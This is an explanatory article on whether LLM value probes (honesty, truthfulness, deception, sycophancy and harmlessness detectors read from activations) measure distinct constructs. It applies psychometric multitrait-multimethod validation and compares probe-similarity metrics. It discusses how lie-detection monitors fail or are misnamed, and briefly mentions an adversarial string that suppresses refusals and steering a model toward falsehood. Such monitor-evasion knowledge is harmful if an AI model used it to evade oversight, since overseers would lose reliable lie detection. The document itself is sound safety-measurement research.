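# Do Differently Named Value Probes Pick Out Distinct Internal Constructs?

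## What is a value probe, and what does its name promise?

A value probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal state to detect a property such as honesty, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or harmlessness. It takes the numbers that the model computes while reading or writing text and outputs a score. Researchers hope these scores will expose lies that the text alone would not reveal. They can also use the same mathematics to push a model toward more or less of the property. The people who build a probe choose its name, and probes with different names may detect the same property.

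A side experiment in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows how the question arises. The researchers were developing a lie detector that relies on a follow-up question. They instructed a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then keep up the lie. The model named the country of a famous city, they asked whether it had lied, and the probe read the model's internal numbers at the yes-or-no answer. To see how much the wording mattered, they trained two more versions, changing only the follow-up question. The "Honest" probe used "Were you being honest with that response?" and the "Truthful" probe used "Was the answer you just gave truthful?"

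Across 30 models, the Honest and Truthful probes each reach a median balanced accuracy of 0.79. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a probe flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag.) Their scores sometimes differ on individual models. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, the Honest probe scores 0.66 and the Truthful probe 0.79, while on GLM-5.1 the Honest probe scores slightly higher. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the probes detect two properties or one property under two names. Two probes that each classify 79 of 100 examples correctly could make the same 21 mistakes, or they could make entirely different mistakes and disagree on 42 examples. Cooney and colleagues were looking for the best wording and did not test whether the two probes agree on individual examples.

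Another pair of nearly identical probes appears in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight existing lie and deception probes. One is the honesty direction from *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential work on reading and controlling models from the inside. The other is a deception detector that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025 from the same factual statements, but with a different fitting method. Von Klinski and colleagues report that the instructions around those statements differ in a single word, with the later probe using "dishonest" where the earlier one used "untruthful". Even that difference may be doubtful, because the template printed in *Representation Engineering* already reads "dishonest".

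### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that list and adds the result back. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. In Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model used throughout this literature, an activation has 8,192 numbers, and the model has 80 layers. Anyone building a probe must therefore choose which layer and tokens to use. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used layer 33 of that model and averaged over the tokens of an answer. The did-you-lie probes use only the yes-or-no answer.

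A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector *w*, which researchers call a direction because it points somewhere in the same 8,192-dimensional space:

score = *w* · *h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … 

To find *w*, the builder assembles a contrast set: positive examples, which supposedly have the property, and negative ones, which supposedly lack it. The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

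*w* = (1/*n*₊) Σ *h*₊ − (1/*n*₋) Σ *h*₋

Here *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*)), where *b* is a constant, and adjusts *w* and *b* to make the labels in the contrast set as probable as possible. The two methods can give different directions from the same examples. A difference of means includes every average difference between the two groups, whereas logistic regression gives more weight to dimensions that help separate the groups and less to those along which the examples vary widely regardless of label.

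Steering adds the same vector to the model's activations during generation. The researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*w*, where α sets the strength and a negative α reverses the effect. When Zou and colleagues subtracted their honesty direction from a model that had just correctly described Mount Everest, it said the world's highest mountain was in the United States. A direction that gives accurate readings may still steer poorly. For a different concept, the pleasantness of a situation, Zou and colleagues found that logistic regression gave the most accurate readings but hardly changed the output when used for steering. The difference of means did best across their tests. Accurate readings show that the activations contain the information, while a steering effect is separate evidence that the direction can influence what the model does.

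Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on a lie probe, and three honest answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a lie with an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 0 means it ranks every pair backwards.

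Balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off between "lie" and "honest" but AUROC doesn't, so the two can differ widely. On models that Cooney and colleagues had fine-tuned to lie, their version of the Goldowsky-Dill detector had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. The detector's ranking was informative, but most of that information was lost at the cut-off, which they had set on ordinary instruction-following text.

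### What the names ordinarily mean

Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest model states what it believes, even if that belief is wrong. Suppose a model has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If it answers "Sydney", it is being honest, although the answer is false. If it is told to lie and answers "Canberra", the answer is true but dishonest.

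"Belief" needs a working definition for a language model. Von Klinski and colleagues define it as the stance that the ordinary assistant takes consistently, over five sampled answers, when nothing gives it a reason to lie. "Lying" also has more than one meaning in this field. Cooney and colleagues adopt a definition that requires a lie to be false as well as disbelieved, so the Canberra answer would not count. Von Klinski and colleagues cite a broader definition, under which stating what one believes to be false is enough. Deception is broader still, since a speaker can mislead with true statements or by leaving something out.

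Sycophancy concerns a third party, the user. A model that agrees with a user who correctly says "Canberra" is agreeable and, normally, truthful and honest too. Agreement becomes a kind of lie only when the model gives up an answer it would otherwise have stood by. Harmlessness depends on consequences, so a true and honest recipe for a poison is still harmful. Refusal, which often serves as a proxy for harmlessness, means declining a request, and a model can decline harmless requests too.

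### What the labels record

Researchers build a probe from a contrast set, not directly from any of these ideas. The label on each example records something about how they produced that example.

| Name on the probe | Typical positive examples | Typical negative examples | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Correct factual statements, such as a city with its right country | The same kind of statement with an error in it | Whether the sentence matches the facts |
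| Honesty | Statements after an instruction to act as an honest person | The same statements after the opposite instruction | Which instruction came first |
| Deception | Replies that deceive, in stories where a character has a motive to do so | Honest replies in similar stories | Whether the reply deceives, within the story |
| Sycophancy | Answers that the model changed to match the user's view | Answers that the model kept | Whether the answer moved toward the user |
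| Harmfulness or refusal | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | What the user asked for |

The honesty row is the most surprising. The statements in Zou and colleagues' contrast set are true on both sides, so the set contains no lies. Their direction separates held-out examples with more than 90% accuracy, but it separates them by whether the model was instructed to be honest or dishonest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) states the general objection, an old one in probing research, that a probe can be highly accurate without detecting the property it is named for. Zou and colleagues also looked at cases in which the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to, and they showed that steering along the direction changes answers. Unlike accuracy alone, evidence of this kind can support the name.

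Their later experiments also show how easily honesty and truthfulness can be conflated. To make models more honest, they built steering vectors from the prompts "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", then measured success on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best method raised a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 54.0%. This gain in truthfulness is also a gain in honesty only if the model already knew the right answers, as they argue it often did.

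A harmfulness probe can stay accurate even when the model mostly stops refusing harmful requests. Zou and colleagues derived a direction for harmfulness from 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions. When they added a nonsensical string of characters that defeats safety training, the model refused only 16% of harmful requests. The direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions more than 90% of the time, so "refusal" would have been a poor name for it.

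Truth and honesty probes have a subtler problem, which comes from how researchers select questions. Cooney and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has told it to lie, and von Klinski and colleagues likewise discard questions on which the assistant is wrong. This selection is reasonable, because a lie detector needs cases where the model demonstrably knows the right answer. But on the remaining questions the model's beliefs are always true, so every honest answer is true and every dishonest one is false. This excludes the "Sydney" and "Canberra" cases, the only ones that could separate an honesty probe from a truth probe. The labels used to train a probe on these answers would therefore fit either name equally well.

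### Constructs, jingle and jangle

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer these properties, called constructs, from people's answers to questions. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named for. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the problem its modern name, after a committee of the American Psychological Association spent 1950 to 1954 working out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Honesty inside a language model is also a construct, because a researcher can check the instruction, the answer and the facts but cannot observe the honesty directly.

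The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they share a label, and the jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley described in 1927, is assuming that they capture different things because their labels differ. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) illustrates both with examples from personality research. "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything" are both used as items for "orderliness", although the first may be about spontaneity. The jangle example is "I finish whatever I begin", which is used as an item for both "grit" and "conscientiousness".

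The problem is large in psychology. Wulff and Mata cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in one database of tests. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* reports that 15 different tests in the same database are called "job satisfaction scale". Jangle gets most of the attention, and *Beyond redundancy* offers a plausible reason: standard statistical tools detect redundant measures fairly easily, while a real difference hidden by a shared word is harder to detect.

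Value probes are open to both errors. If the Honest and Truthful versions of the did-you-lie probe measure the same thing, treating them as two measures is a jangle. If Zou and colleagues' "honest person" and "truthful answer" prompts yield different directions, calling both "honesty" is a jingle. Evidence from a neighboring field gives little reason to assume that anyone has already checked for these errors. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 influential language-processing papers that measure social concepts such as bias in text. None fully demonstrated that its measure was distinct from nuisance factors such as topic and style, and only one fully established agreement with an independent measure of the same concept. Those papers do not concern probes on activations, but they take much the same step from a convenient vector to a meaningful word. Psychologists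 check this step mainly with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways.

### Why it matters for anyone relying on several probes

Suppose a developer monitors a model with an honesty probe, a truthfulness probe and a deception probe, and each misses 20% of lies. If their misses are independent, all three together miss only 0.8% of lies (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they are the same probe under three names, they still miss 20%, and when none of them detects a lie, the developer should be no more confident than with one probe. Real probes probably fall somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from their names.

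When two honesty probes measure different constructs despite their shared name (the jingle fallacy), a team may wrongly trust its own probe because the other passed a demanding test. Wrong names can also lead to misdiagnosis. If an honesty probe flags a statement and a truth probe does not, the natural interpretation is that the model has said something true that it does not believe, but this interpretation is useful only if both probes measure what they are named for.

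How closely a probe must match its name depends on what it is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many and can be useful even if it picks up general misbehavior rather than lying. Under the strong hope, it supports confident claims about what a model believes, for instance that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. A misnamed probe can still fulfill the weak hope, provided nobody treats it and another probe of the same construct as independent evidence. A probe that detects the instruction instead of the belief can't fulfill the strong hope, however high its AUROC, because those claims depend on the probe measuring what its name says.

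## How do psychologists tell whether two tests measure the same thing?

Psychologists start by giving both tests to the same people and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall in step, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. Two tests can correlate highly because they measure the same trait or because their scores depend on the same quirk of procedure. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. He thought this too high to believe and blamed a "halo effect", in which a rater who thinks well of someone tends to rate everything about that person highly.

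In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to separate the two explanations. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlate every score with every other. They treat each test as a "trait-method unit", because its scores depend on both the trait and the method. Method variance is the part of the variation in scores that comes from the method. For a value probe, the trait is the property in its name, and the method includes the contrast set and the fitting recipe.

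### Four kinds of correlation

Any two scores in the matrix share a trait, a method, both or neither.

| Trait | Method | Technical name | What a high correlation suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Monotrait-monomethod, or reliability | The measure gives consistent scores |
| Same | Different | Monotrait-heteromethod, or validity | Different methods agree about the trait |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod | The traits are related, or the method affects both scores |
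| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod | The traits are related, or the methods overlap |

Reliability and validity both involve agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, but the attempts are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. If a researcher trains two honesty probes on random halves of one contrast set, agreement between the probes is evidence of reliability. It is little evidence that either probe detects honesty, because any flaw in the contrast set would affect both.

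An early matrix from a 1934 study by Truman Kelley, who had earlier described the jangle fallacy, and A. C. Krey shows how misleading reliability can be. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive", and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The honesty ratings had a respectable reliability of 0.80, but they correlated almost as highly with the ratings of courtesy (0.74) and school drive (0.78). Their correlation with honesty on the word-association test was only 0.12, slightly lower than their correlation with courtesy on that test (0.14). The children had apparently rated their classmates' honesty mostly by their general opinion of them. Campbell and Fiske saw "almost total invalidity" in these data. The high correlations between ratings of different traits were one sign of this invalidity, which could not be detected from the reliabilities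 alone.

### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske ask four things of a matrix, in this order:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. Otherwise there is no sign that the methods measure anything in common.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. Otherwise the agreement could come from something that runs through all the scores, such as a good general impression. This may seem too obvious to need stating, but they found that published measures often fail it.
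3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Otherwise the method may matter more than the trait.
4. The pattern of correlations between traits should be the same whichever methods produced the scores. If honesty is closer to courtesy than to poise in ratings, it should also be closer in test scores. Otherwise the apparent relationships between the traits may come from one particular method.

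The first criterion concerns convergent evidence, and the other three concern discriminant evidence. When the first fails, one or both of the methods may not measure the trait, or the trait may be a collection of separate tendencies, each tied to its own situation. If an honesty matrix fails the first criterion, the probes may be bad, or the model may have no unified honesty to detect.

Convergent and discriminant evidence also differ in how much is enough. Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly distinct methods as a minimum for convergence. Discriminant evidence is never complete, because a researcher can only show that a measure differs from the other measures in the matrix. They note that a test of social poise should be easy to distinguish from a test of aesthetic interests, but it also has to differ from a test of leadership. Comparing a measure with the ones most similar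 to it is therefore the most demanding test.

Requiring same-trait correlations to exceed same-method correlations is still a hard test, even with modern data. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied updated versions of the criteria to 18,047 eighth-graders in four countries. They measured traits such as self-concept and achievement in five school subjects, and treated the subjects as the methods. The same trait in different subjects correlated 0.43 on average. That was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject. They also added a fifth criterion, that the average correlation between traits should be about equal under each method. If it is much higher under one method, that method probably contributes more to the scores.

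### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher builds two probes for each of honesty, sycophancy and harmlessness. The first probe for each trait is built from examples that differ in whether the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation, asks for the trait. The second is built from responses that human judges have labelled as showing the trait or not. The researcher then scores the same answers with all six probes, so the model's answers take the place of the people tested in a psychological study. A higher score always means more of the named trait. The matrix below is invented.

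| | Honesty (prompts) | Sycophancy (prompts) | Harmlessness (prompts) | Honesty (responses) | Sycophancy (responses) | Harmlessness (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (prompts) | (0.95) | | | | | |
| Sycophancy (prompts) | 0.80 | (0.94) | | | | |
| Harmlessness (prompts) | 0.82 | 0.78 | (0.96) | | | |
| Honesty (responses) | **0.42** | 0.29 | 0.32 | (0.95) | | |
| Sycophancy (responses) | 0.31 | **0.38** | 0.28 | 0.80 | (0.96) | |
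| Harmlessness (responses) | 0.33 | 0.27 | **0.40** | 0.81 | 0.79 | (0.94) |

Reliabilities are in parentheses, and the correlations between probes with the same name are in bold.

Taken alone, the honesty results look good by the standards of personality testing. The two honesty probes each have a reliability of 0.95, and they correlate at 0.42 despite using quite different methods. In the ratings of trainee clinical psychologists that Campbell and Fiske considered typical of the field's best, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at only 0.31 to 0.46 for the most successful traits. The correlation of 0.42 is also higher than any between an honesty probe and a probe that differs in both name and method, the highest of which is 0.33.

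The problem is that probes with different names correlate strongly when they are built by the same method. The honesty probe built from prompts correlates 0.80 with the sycophancy probe and 0.82 with the harmlessness probe, both also built from prompts. Any other probe built from prompts predicts that honesty probe's scores far better than the other honesty probe does.

Some simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the method dominates. Assume that each score is a sum of independent parts, that each part is the same size in every probe, and that the total variance is 1. Using the averages in the matrix:

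- Probes with different names and different methods share only what is common to all six probes: general = 0.30.
- Probes with the same name and different methods also share the trait: general + trait = 0.40, so trait = 0.10.
- Probes with different names and the same method share the method instead: general + method = 0.80, so method = 0.50.

The average reliability of 0.95 leaves 0.05 for random error. The last 0.05 is consistent variation specific to one combination of trait and method. So the method accounts for half of the variation in scores and the named trait for a tenth. High reliability doesn't rule this out, because a quirk of method that recurs every time makes the scores more consistent.

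### Correcting for random error

Random error lowers correlations, so two unreliable tests can look more distinct than they are. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = *r*_xy / √(*r*_xx · *r*_yy)

Here *r*_xy is the correlation between the tests, and *r*_xx and *r*_yy are their reliabilities. If two tests correlate 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √0.56, or about 0.80, which is quite strong overlap rather than moderate.

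In Kelley's data, honesty on the word-association test correlated only 0.12 with rated honesty. The test's low reliability, 0.38, explains little of this poor agreement, since correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to only 0.22. The same correction raises the correlation between rated honesty and rated courtesy from 0.74 to 0.91, which more strongly suggests that the ratings barely distinguish the two traits.

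Rönkkö and Cho (2022) explain in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* that the formula's main limit is its assumption that anything besides the construct that affects one test's scores is unrelated to the other construct and to anything else that affects the other test's scores. Two tests that share a method violate this assumption. In the invented matrix, correction raises the average correlation between differently named tests that share a method from 0.80 to 0.84, but most of that 0.84 comes from the method, so we can't treat it as the correlation between the underlying traits. The formula can also produce correlations above 1, which are impossible.

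### How different do different traits have to be?

Rönkkö and Cho define discriminant evidence as a correlation between two measures that, after correction for measurement error, is low enough in absolute value to treat the measures as capturing distinct constructs. The correlation doesn't have to be zero, because researchers could then apply the standard only to the rare pairs of constructs that are unrelated.

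A model that abandons its own answer to please a user is both sycophantic and dishonest, so good measures of honesty and sycophancy should correlate negatively. The correlation should not be perfect, because a model can also lie for reasons other than to please someone. The definitions of honesty and harmlessness don't overlap in this way, so it would be reasonable to predict a correlation near zero, provided the sample of answers doesn't link them artificially.

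Researchers should write down predictions like these before they look at the data, because almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards. In the invented matrix, honesty and sycophancy have a correlation of +0.80 within each method, though we would expect a negative one. Yet the matrix passes the fourth criterion, because honesty is closest to harmlessness and sycophancy is farthest from it under every combination of methods. Nobody would have predicted that order from what the words mean.

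A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason if every measure uses the same method. Campbell and Fiske describe a study of attitudes toward fathers, bosses and peers. In interviews, attitudes toward father and boss correlated 0.64, as a general attitude toward authority would predict. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by a checklist of descriptive traits, the correlation fell to 0.19 (father by interview, boss by checklist) and 0.08 (the reverse). Even the interview and checklist measures of attitude toward the boss did not agree with each other (−0.10).

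Psychologists disagree about how highly two supposedly different constructs can correlate before their distinctness is in doubt. Some set the limit at 0.70, and others at 0.85 or 0.90. Rönkkö and Cho found that researchers nearly always see a problem above 0.90 and seldom see one below 0.80, but judge values in between inconsistently. One group accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct with a corrected correlation of 0.83, while another criticized grit and conscientiousness as redundant at 0.84. Some methodologists have used simulations to justify a cut-off of 0.85, but Rönkkö and Cho argue that such results largely reflect how the simulations were designed.

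They propose grades instead of a single line. The grade depends on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation (or on the lower end, with its sign removed, if the correlation is negative):

| End of the interval farthest from zero | Grade |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | No evidence of a problem |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Marginal problem |
| 0.90 to 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or above | Severe problem |

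Even with this scheme, researchers still have to think about what the constructs are. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population and still be distinct, with different causes and consequences. Two measures of the same quantity can also correlate well below 1. Suppose one thermometer works only above freezing and another works only below, and each shows zero when the temperature is outside its range. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45. Similarly, a sycophancy probe that responds only to agreement with a user and an honesty probe that responds only to open admissions could correlate well below 1 even if both reflect the same underlying property.

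Another weakness of cut-offs, more serious for probes, is that they don't show how much of a correlation comes from a shared method. Rönkkö and Cho's review of three leading journals in organizational research covered 105 articles that assessed discriminant validity, and only one used a multitrait-multimethod matrix, so most of the experience behind the usual cut-offs comes from tests that share a method. In the invented matrix, the corrected correlation between probes within each method averages 0.84, which would narrowly count as distinct under a cut-off of 0.85 and as overlapping under 0.70. Neither result would show that most of the correlation came from the method.

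Correlations also depend on the sample. Campbell and Fiske warn that they fall when the people in a study vary little on a trait, but a badly chosen sample can also raise them. For example, lie-detection researchers usually keep only the questions the model is known to answer correctly, and on those questions even perfect, separate measures of honesty and truth would correlate at 1.

### Models that split a score into trait, method and error

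The arithmetic for the invented matrix relied on convenient assumptions, above all that the traits and methods are independent and contribute equally to every score. Since the 1970s psychologists have tried to do without them by using confirmatory factor analysis. In this technique the researcher specifies which unobserved factors lie behind each score, and a program estimates how strongly each factor contributes. In simplified form, the standard model, which Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, sets out in full, is:

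score = constant + λ_T · trait + λ_M · method + error

The weights λ_T and λ_M are called loadings. If the scores and factors are standardized and the trait, method and error parts are independent, λ_T² is the share of a score's variance due to the trait and λ_M² is the share due to the method. The traits can correlate with one another, and so can the methods.

In practice, the model often fails to give usable estimates. In *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Brannick and Spector (1990) fitted it to 18 published matrices and got impossible values, such as negative variances or correlations above 1, for 17 of them. The estimates did not converge for 12 of the matrices. Small samples could not explain this, since seven of the eight largest studies also gave bad solutions. In one of their simulations, the program finished without warning but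 returned the wrong values.

The invented matrix would be too small for this model anyway, because with two methods the model needs at least four traits. With three traits, the six probes give 15 different correlations, but the model has 16 unknowns: 12 loadings, three correlations between traits and one between methods. A fourth trait would raise the totals to 28 correlations and 23 unknowns, although having more correlations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

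One popular alternative drops the method factors and lets measures that share a method be correlated in the variation that the traits don't explain. Marsh and Bailey compared the two models on 255 real and 180 simulated matrices in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*. The alternative gave proper solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones, compared with 24% and 22% for the standard model. However, the alternative assumes that the methods are uncorrelated. Conway, Lievens and colleagues identify this assumption as its theoretical weakness in *Bias in the Correlated Uniqueness Model for MTMM Data*. Two probe-building methods that reuse the same statements would probably violate it.

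The right model also depends on the kind of methods used. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, distinguish interchangeable methods, such as randomly chosen students who rate a professor, from structurally different ones, such as a person's own report and a parent's. For structurally different methods, they favor choosing one method as the reference and modelling how the others differ from it. If every method gets its own factor instead, one of these factors often collapses to almost nothing, which changes the meaning of the trait factor. In one study of quality of life, the factor specific to mental health collapsed, so the supposedly general factor became a mental health factor. In their simulations, the usual measures of fit often did not reveal that the model was wrong.

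Whether a factor counts as "method" or trait also depends partly on what the researcher wants to measure. Maul notes that a method factor still describes differences between people. A factor for oral exams, for example, may be skill at speaking, which some researchers would want to measure as a trait. Similarly, a probe's sensitivity to instructions is a nuisance to someone studying honesty but the object of study for someone interested in how models follow instructions. Correlations also miss some method effects. If one method raises every score by the same amount, no correlation in the matrix changes.

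The variance common to all the scores, which was 0.30 of the total in the invented example, is also hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss a real case in which four tests measured knowledge of mechanical or electrical facts with verbal or pictorial questions. The psychologist P. E. Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance was common to all four tests, about 21% was specific to the form of question and only about 11% to the subject. The common part could be general technical knowledge, which the tests should measure, or just skill at multiple-choice tests. More data of the same kind would not settle which it is. The only remedy is to add less similar methods and less related traits.

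## How can two probes be compared?

To apply the multitrait-multimethod matrix to probes, a researcher has to choose traits, methods, and test-takers. A probe's method includes its contrast set, its fitting recipe, and the layer and tokens it reads. The test-takers can be inputs to one model, such as 2,000 answers that every probe scores, or different models, each with one overall score per probe.

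Correlations across inputs are the relevant evidence on whether two names pick out one thing inside a model, because they show whether two probes in the same model respond to the same answers. Correlations across models show whether models that score high on one property also score high on another, which could happen because some developers train harder for both.

Each cell of the matrix also needs a number, and there are four main candidates.

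| Comparison | What the researcher does | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Measures the angle between the two directions | The directions nearly coincide |
| Score correlation | Runs both probes on the same inputs and correlates the scores | The probes respond to the same inputs |
| Transfer AUROC | Trains a probe on one trait's examples and tests it on another's | The first probe can do the second probe's job |
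| Accuracy after erasure | Removes the information about one trait, then trains a new probe for the other | The activations hold information about the second trait that the first doesn't cover |

### From directions to correlations

The score correlation is closest to what psychologists compute, and it can be calculated from the two directions and the spread of the activations. Probe A's score is *w*_A · *h* plus a constant, and probe B's is *w*_B · *h* plus another constant. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations over the test inputs. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number in the activation, and its other entries hold the covariance of each pair of numbers.

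The covariance of two weighted sums is the sum of *w*_A,i · *w*_B,j · cov(*h*_i, *h*_j) over every pair of positions *i* and *j*. In matrix form this is *w*_A′Σ*w*_B. The variance of A's score is the same expression with A in both places, *w*_A′Σ*w*_A. The constants drop out, because adding a constant changes neither variance nor covariance. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so:

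corr(A, B) = *w*_A′Σ*w*_B / √(*w*_A′Σ*w*_A · *w*_B′Σ*w*_B)

Ordinary cosine similarity is the same formula without Σ. The two agree if the activations vary equally in every direction, which they don't in practice. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, study the covariance-weighted version under the name in their title. (The better-known Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of Σ, because it compares data points and not weights.)

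Two examples show how much the numbers can differ. Suppose an activation has only three components, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 100, 1 and 1.

In the first example, the directions are (0.3, 0.954, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.954). Both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes them look almost unrelated. The covariance of their scores is 100 × 0.09 = 9, and each score has a variance of 100 × 0.09 + 0.91 = 9.91, so the correlation between the scores is 9 / 9.91, or 0.91. Each probe puts little weight on the first number, but that number varies so much that it dominates both scores.

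In the second example, the directions are (0.1, 0.995, 0) and (−0.1, 0.995, 0). Their cosine is −0.01 + 0.99 = 0.98, so they look like the same probe, but their scores are almost uncorrelated. The covariance of the scores is 100 × (−0.01) + 0.99 = −0.01, and each variance is 1.99, so the correlation is about −0.005. The large shared weights on the second coordinate add about as much covariance as the small opposed weights on the first coordinate remove.

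Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others. In the activations that Ying and colleagues used to study truthfulness, most of the variance lay in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. The other dimensions hardly affect any score, but they count fully in a cosine. A few very large coordinates can also dominate a cosine. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), this made cosines between two models' safety directions range from 0.63 to 0.99 across splits of the same data when the researchers used raw activations.

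Cosines also depend on how the activations are scaled. Many recipes divide each coordinate of the activation by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. To compare the resulting weights with weights fitted to raw activations, researchers must first divide each weight by the same standard deviation, which leaves the probe's scores unchanged. Correlating the two probes' scores doesn't require this conversion, and it also works for probes that read different layers.

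Another reason a low cosine is weak evidence of different traits is that the fitting method alone can produce it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes that predict whether a model will solve a task. The median cosine between a probe's weights and the activation pattern that varies with its score was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another. That pattern was almost identical to the difference of means. The weights point in a different direction because a classifier uses some dimensions only to cancel noise in others.

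Two directions can also differ in angle and still steer a model similarly. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two vectors per trait, one extracted from a difference of means and the other from the direction of greatest variance. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their behavioral effects differed little. This similarity is weaker evidence if neither vector had much effect, but it is still a reason not to infer from the angle between two vectors whether they represent the same trait.

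### How high is high?

Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, or 0.011 in an 8,192-dimensional space. A cosine of 0.09 between two probes would then be eight standard deviations above chance but still show very little agreement, so a cosine above chance is not enough to show that two probes are similar.

Score correlations have a higher chance level because it depends on the number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 100 effective dimensions, random directions typically give score correlations of around 0.1 in magnitude. In the three-number example, where one dimension has nearly all the variance, most pairs of random directions would give correlations above 0.8 or below −0.8. The two probes in that example do rank inputs alike, with a correlation of 0.91, but this may have nothing to do with the traits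 they are named after. If the dominant dimension reflects answer length, both probes mostly measure length. A more useful baseline is the correlation between probes built by the same method for unrelated traits, which the matrix's different-trait, same-method cells provide.

The reliability cells can't be filled by repeating the same test, as a psychologist might do with a person, because a probe always gives the same activation the same score. The random error comes from the choice of training examples. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measures it by comparing directions from two halves of a contrast set. It keeps all examples on one topic in the same half, since a shared topic would inflate the agreement. The task-solving study instead compared five versions of each probe, trained on overlapping data. In the least similar pair, the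 median cosine was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference of means. The difference of means was more repeatable, but that does not make it more valid.

### What transfer adds

A transfer test checks whether a probe trained for one trait can classify examples of another. Success is easy to interpret, but an AUROC below 0.5 is also informative. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on lies in an unusual setting, where the user expects false statements. Its AUROC on ordinary true and false statements was only about 0.28. It ranked most pairs of true and false statements in the wrong order, so it was using something related to truth with the sign reversed.

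Transfer and score correlation are closely related mathematically. Let *s* be the gap between the average scores that probe A gives to B's positive and negative examples, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, A's AUROC on B's task is Φ(*s*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a probe trained on B's examples separates them almost perfectly, its score is practically the label, and A's correlation with that score is about *s*/√(4 + *s*²) when the two groups are the same size.

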